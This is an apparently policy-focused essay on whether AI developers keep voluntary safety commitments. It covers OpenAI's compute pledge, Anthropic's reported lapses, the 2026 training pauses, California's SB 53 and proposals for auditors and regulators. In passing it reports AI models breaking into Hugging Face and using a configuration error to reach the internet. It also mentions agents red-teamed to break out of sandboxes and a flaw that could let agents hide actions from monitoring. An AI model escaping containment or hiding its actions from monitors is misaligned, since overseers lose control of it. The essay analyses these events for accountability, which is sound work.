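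OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to a fifth of the company's computing power. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips, even though its total use was far below the promised level. Five of the people said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, lost influence after voting to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

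In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office that summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI to describe how it was meeting the 20 per cent commitment or, if it was not, to say what share of its computing resources went to safety research. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise. The company gave no figure for the computing resources it had used. Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV (2024) that the 20 per cent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

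The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it described the purpose as solving the alignment of superintelligence (AI more capable than any human), which is much narrower than safety in general. On Altman's reading, even the expensive monitoring that OpenAI added in August 2026 would presumably count towards the total, which few readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected.

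The amount is as unclear as the purpose. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or very little until the last. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled it every year. Setting aside either 20 units or 5 units each year would fit the announcement. Twenty units would be 20 per cent of its capacity in the first year and 2.5 per cent in the fourth, while 5 units would be 5 per cent and then about 0.6 per cent.

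The four years end in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI has not yet broken the promise. By then, the team the company created to do the work will have been gone for three years. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI failed the people most likely to have relied on the pledge, regardless of the final total.

### Lapses that Anthropic reported

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's early compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy comes from a list of shortcomings the company published in October 2024. The list includes late tests, replaced test tasks, and two lapses that matter more.

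Some of the tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance. Testers can, for example, prompt the model to reason step by step, or let it try many times and count its best attempt. A test without these methods can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low and had already disclosed the gap in an internal report. It also began to track such gaps systematically.

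In one field, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to provide the safety margin its policy required, which was enough warning to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It then changed the policy to acknowledge this.

Anthropic deserves credit for the list, since nobody outside the company could easily have discovered a missing prompt or an inadequate margin. Its response was less reassuring. The two lessons it drew were that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better. Each change to the policy may have been sensible, but in most of these cases the company brought the rule closer to what it had done.

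A company's review also covers only what the company chooses to examine. Anthropic's list was about the policy itself, so it would not have included a problem with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the Trust appeared to have fallen short of a significant commitment. Time magazine, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors.

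Anthropic has kept other promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than that one, and it did so for Opus 4.6. In April it announced that it had met two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap by launching several ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how long to keep data. These were modest goals. A company has more control over whether it launches a project than over whether the project succeeds, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

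### The pauses of 2026

The pledges described so far mostly required companies to publish, test or spend. In 2026 developers had to decide whether to stop, which would cost them more.

Immediately after one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI wrote that it restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

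On 18 August, after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a pause of about two weeks in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. As Constantin reported, the company had also paused its largest training run. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

The pause was partial. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, some training and testing of Astra already met the new security standards, while a significant number of workloads stayed stopped until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Each piece of stopped work therefore resumed when it met a security standard that OpenAI had been writing during the pause.

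OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing the training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, less than a month after the pause began.

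OpenAI also shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training environments and the cyber evaluations that outside organisations were running on its models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published.

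### Whether the rules required the pauses

A pause is evidence that a commitment works only if the commitment helped cause it. OpenAI's commitment fairly clearly did not cause its first step, in July. Managers decided to stop the work after they saw what had happened. The thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, and none of them covers a break-in.

The August pause is harder to classify. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown on Astra. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its new safeguards, but told reporters that these were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman's explanation was looser, because it relied on the company's feeling that it should act instead of a threshold. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping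 the pace of safety and alignment".

OpenAI's actions also fit the rule imperfectly. The rule called for a halt to work on Astra, but OpenAI stopped only part of that work. The company also imposed its new monitoring on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the rule did not require. Its managers seem to have been responding more to danger in general than to this one provision.

The threshold may still have had an important effect. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after it reached them, before releasing the model and at a time when nobody outside the company could have demanded an explanation. Without a defined Critical level, OpenAI might have seen the same test results as one more sign of progress. A rule can make a company report a danger promptly even if its managers then decide for themselves how to respond.

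In September an incident again prompted the pause. The framework arguably applied here too, because Astra had by then reached the Critical level and the escape showed that OpenAI's controls were weaker than it had thought. But the framework did not call for training to stop after a containment failure, or specify for how long. OpenAI chose the scope of the pause, designed the tests that followed, and judged when the results were good enough.

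The shelved release is more closely tied to the framework, which does set conditions for releasing dangerous models. But OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, so outsiders could not tell whether it was applying that rule or using its own judgement.

Anthropic seems to have made its pauses by choice. It had already dropped its general promise to pause, and in April it had clarified that it was "free to take measures such as pausing" even when the policy did not require them. Within months it had stopped some work. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a developer can restrain itself without a rigid rule, although stopping particular environments and evaluations is much less than the pause Anthropic had once promised.

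### What a short pause is evidence of

A company can stop more easily after an incident than because of a forecast. After a break-in, nobody inside the company can plausibly argue that the danger is imaginary, customers and governments are watching, and a second accident would be far more embarrassing than the first. Stopping then serves both safety and the company's own interests, at least for a few weeks. If-then commitments are meant to apply earlier, when a model has reached a dangerous level but nothing has gone wrong.

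A two-week pause after a public break-in seems to be weaker evidence that a developer would keep a promise to stop for a year than a pause prompted by a forecast alone. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all developers are reliable, meaning they would keep such a promise. If 95 per cent of the reliable developers and 80 per cent of the others would pause after a break-in, seeing that pause should raise the probability that a developer is reliable only from 50 to about 54 per cent. If 60 per cent of the reliable developers and 10 per cent of the others would pause because of a forecast alone, seeing that pause should raise it to about 86 per cent.

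Of the cases in this record, OpenAI's response to Astra on 7 August comes closest to stopping at a forecast threshold. But it came only weeks after the break-in, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have done the same without that incident. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when nothing comparable had happened, OpenAI chose the reading of its framework that required less.

The pauses were still real sacrifices. Engineers rebuilt research environments, and one company stopped training even though its rivals did not have to. But the longest general pause lasted weeks, and no AI developer has yet had to stop for the months or years that Anthropic feared its old policy would require. The pledges that held in other industries also required little of their members at first.

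Outsiders know most of this only because the companies told them. A shelved release is partly visible, since anyone can see that the model is not on sale, but a training pause happens inside a data centre. OpenAI explained on 23 October how it had resumed training, three weeks after the restart. By then, it had reviewed its agents' activity and, as a result, informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving them. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

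## How law and outside checks make voluntary commitments binding

Outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on goodwill to hold a developer to its safety framework. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the European Union has written similar documents into its rules. Both attached legal duties to a kind of document that companies were already writing and publishing voluntarily.

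### From company policy to legal duty in California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) starts from the finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some reported too little to protect the public. It follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor that favours a "trust but verify" approach. The law's main duties fall on any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

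Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it fails in any of these duties, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

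Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer whose rule requires filters that stop 99 out of 100 attacks, releases a model with filters that stop only 95. Before SB 53, Larch would have risked only its reputation, but now it could also be fined. If its framework contains an escape clause, however, the law enforces that clause along with the rest of the framework, so Larch can use it without a violation. If Larch avoids the rule by reading "novice" narrowly, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the reading is wrong.

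The law excuses a developer's false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such excuse for failing to comply. A company that sincerely misreads an ambiguous safeguard, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.3-Codex, could therefore defend itself against a charge of misleading the public and still have broken its framework.

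The fine is small for the companies concerned. Even for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and a company with $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The law sets no rule for counting violations, so a month of non-compliance might be one violation or many. An official finding that a company broke its commitments would probably hurt it more than the fine. The law makes such a finding more likely by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

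### The European Union, New York and Illinois

In the European Union, the underlying law is the AI Act. GovAI explains that a chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out the relevant provisions. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign must review their frameworks yearly and send each update, with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that the AI Office therefore already has the documents it would need to check every signatory's changelog against the text.

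New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York law, like California's, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report on their models' capabilities and risks. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement, which California's law lacks. A developer in California must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it could truthfully write that it seldom uses them.

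### What the laws leave to the developer

California lets each developer set its own thresholds. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk roughly as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But each company chooses which test results count as a warning and which safeguards must follow. A company with a lax framework can therefore comply while a more careful company breaks the law by falling short of its own stricter framework.

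A developer may also loosen its thresholds. It must publish and justify any "material modification" within thirty days, but the Attorney General cannot reject the change for being poorly justified.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the phrase, and Zhu observes that the phrase applies to a framework as a whole, not to each commitment. A company might therefore argue that removing one commitment is immaterial when its framework contains many. Anthropic's contained about 70, by Zhu's count.

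California's definition of risk is stricter than several companies' own policies in one respect. It excludes dangers from information already available elsewhere in similar form, but not if the other source is an AI model of the same general kind. Larch therefore cannot argue that a danger no longer counts under the law because a rival's unprotected model already poses it, though it can still write an escape clause about rivals into its framework.

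### Whether enforcement weakens the text

A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If Larch could be fined for missing a target of 99 out of 100, but hardly ever for failing to provide "robust filters", its lawyers will prefer the second wording. A law meant to make commitments firmer could lead companies to stop making the precise ones that outsiders find most useful.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 seems to bear this out. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this would cover its duties under SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain its voluntary policy, even where the RSP went beyond the law or differed from it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real".

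A more favourable explanation is that a separate legal document lets Anthropic keep ambitious goals in its RSP. The RSP contains recommendations for the whole industry and goals that Anthropic may not reach, and a company would stop publishing such goals if it could be fined for missing them. But Anthropic's most demanding promises may then be in the RSP, which is harder to enforce than the legal document.

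The separation might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the RSP fairly well. The Attorney General could argue that both documents bind the company, though Anthropic could reply that it has designated only one of them as its framework. Either way, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to whatever a company publishes, including a voluntary policy.

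When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning practices such as publishing their frameworks and test results. That claim was about transparency, and the law has done less to preserve the commitments themselves. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause.

The compliance framework also provides some evidence against the objection. Zhu found that Anthropic promises a changelog in it as well as the justification that SB 53 requires, which is more than the law demands. Developers also loosen their rules without the threat of a fine, as OpenAI did when it weakened most of the commitments in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before California passed the law.

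Comparing Anthropic's two documents commitment by commitment would be a better test. The objection would be stronger if the legal text said "may" where the voluntary one says "will", or left out its numbers. Equally firm wording in both would weaken the objection, as would evidence that developers the law doesn't cover weakened their texts just as quickly. So far there is little sign that the law has had an effect. In the six revisions Zhu traced from before SB 53 came into force, developers weakened, removed or relocated 78 per cent of the commitments they changed, compared with 72 per cent in the six since. But twelve revisions are too few to show whether the law had an effect, and companies knew it was coming.

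A higher fine would give developers more reason to comply, but also more reason to promise less. Legislators could avoid the second effect by setting minimum contents for a framework, such as a test for every threshold and a result that would count as reaching it. Larch's lawyers could then no longer choose "robust filters" as the safer wording.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

An outside reviewer can examine matters that would seldom reach a court, such as whether a company's estimate of risk is sound. GovAI explains that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy required independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had significantly redacted it. The reviewer would assess whether the redactions materially changed the report's conclusions. A third party would also check once a year whether Anthropic had followed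 its main procedures. Anthropic argued that broader review was not yet feasible because no established organisations did such work. GovAI replied that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" in the meantime, and that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them.

By June 2026 Anthropic had proposed that the law go further and require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that this evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one.

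Assigning evaluators to companies, rather than letting companies choose, could make a large difference in a borderline case. Suppose each of three evaluators independently has a 30 per cent chance of concluding that a model is below a threshold. A company that must accept its assigned evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of getting that result. If the company can consult all three and publish the result it prefers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

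An independent reviewer who reads a finished report depends on what the company put into it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that although the company's reports ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could notice that staff had skipped a test or disagreed about a result, even if the report mentioned neither.

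Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with these evaluators. thezvi welcomes this but thinks the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings reflected the same conflict between giving access and protecting intellectual property. Access also does not give an evaluator the power to stop a release.

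In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Six companies can watch each other fairly easily, which gives the accord an advantage over many industry pledges. But auditors had no measurable effect on the chemical industry's emissions, so much will depend on whether the accord's auditors examine the models or only the paperwork. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

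### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Amodei's November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. It has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in some detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
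2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait.
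5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

The last principle would turn the if-then commitment into law. Unlike SB 53, it would let a public authority impose the delay regardless of the company's own framework. Legislators would still have to set the thresholds and define what counts as reaching them, both of which developers have found difficult.

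Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could remove its duties. Amodei also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety rule, which would prevent a developer from using a lax framework as a defence.

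Anthropic announced several voluntary steps at the same time. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

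Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe for internal use. The wait gives staff a chance to study the model before it contributes to its successors. It addresses the danger behind Anthropic's AI research threshold, for which the RSP itself requires no delay.

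The training delay is better evidence of restraint than the pauses that followed break-ins, because Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, the delay came after a summer of incidents across the industry, and Anthropic itself will decide in January whether it has done enough. Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period at least four times as long as Anthropic's. That difference fits his view that competition limits what one company can do alone, but it is also easier for a company to recommend a long wait than to undertake one.

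Amodei also makes a new and very broad promise in the essay. He believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out if it could not. The promise is worded as an if-then commitment but has no threshold or test, so nobody outside Anthropic could show that it was time to stop.

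### Listing every change

Zhu proposes a modest addition to existing laws. When a developer revises its framework, it would have to list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form readers can check against the text. A justification can explain why a framework changed without identifying which commitments changed. Developers left roughly two-thirds of material changes unclear in their own accounts, and Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect.

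Listing the changes to a framework would take a developer little extra work, since its staff have to edit the text anyway. It would also help auditors, who may check a company's conduct against the latest version without knowing that last year's required more, and so accept each unannounced change as the new standard.

A redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones, so Zhu seems too generous in thinking that it would automatically satisfy the duty. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, two of the five material changes also came with no statement of whether they made the commitment stricter or looser. A useful list would need both the redline and a short entry for each commitment, including those that became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

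Disputes about whether a change weakens or strengthens a commitment should be manageable, since the AI models that recoded a sample of Zhu's entries mostly agreed on which commitments had become weaker. But a developer that reinterpreted a threshold without rewording it would have no change to list, unless the law also required it to publish new interpretations. Regulators should also require companies to keep old versions online, which Anthropic has not done with its compliance framework.

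### Who should judge an unclear threshold

Even if the law requires a company to respect its thresholds, someone has to decide whether a model has reached one. Under SB 53 the developer decides first, and a court would consider the question only if the Attorney General sued.

The developer knows its models best and can act quickly. OpenAI announced stricter controls on Astra a day after it began to have doubts. By contrast, METR's investigation of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, nearly three times as long as the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. But the developer also has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding, and Karnofsky has described how this put pressure on Anthropic's assessors.

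An auditor that the company cannot choose or dismiss is free of this pressure. If it works with several developers, it can also interpret commitments the same way for all of them. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up did not settle whether the company had reached its threshold of a twofold speed-up, so someone still had to decide how much doubt was acceptable. An auditor's expertise in testing models does not entitle it to make that decision for everyone a mistake would harm.

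A regulator has a better claim to decide, because it acts for the public and can hold every developer to the same standard, so that a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. But it may lack the resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory government tests before release. Under the proposal, evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up. It thinks a government body could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading companies to assess.

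A regulator may also lack the will to enforce commitments. InfoCom reports that Trump has cited competition with China as a reason for lighter rules. Officials who shared that view might decide every unclear case in the companies' favour.

Dividing the decision between a regulator and an auditor would therefore be sensible. The regulator could set the standard of proof before anyone has seen a result. It might rule, for instance, that a developer must treat a numerical threshold as reached whenever the 95 per cent confidence interval includes or lies above it. An assigned auditor would then produce the estimate. The developer could always act earlier or more strictly, but it could not decide alone that a doubtful result fell short of the threshold.

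Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to treat its rate of progress as doubled in November 2026, because METR's interval included two. The regulator would still have needed a standard for the threshold's less exact conditions, such as whether automation accounted for much of the speed-up. The rule would also give companies a reason to help auditors measure more precisely. If METR had narrowed its interval to between 1.8 and 1.95, Anthropic could have shown it was still below the threshold.
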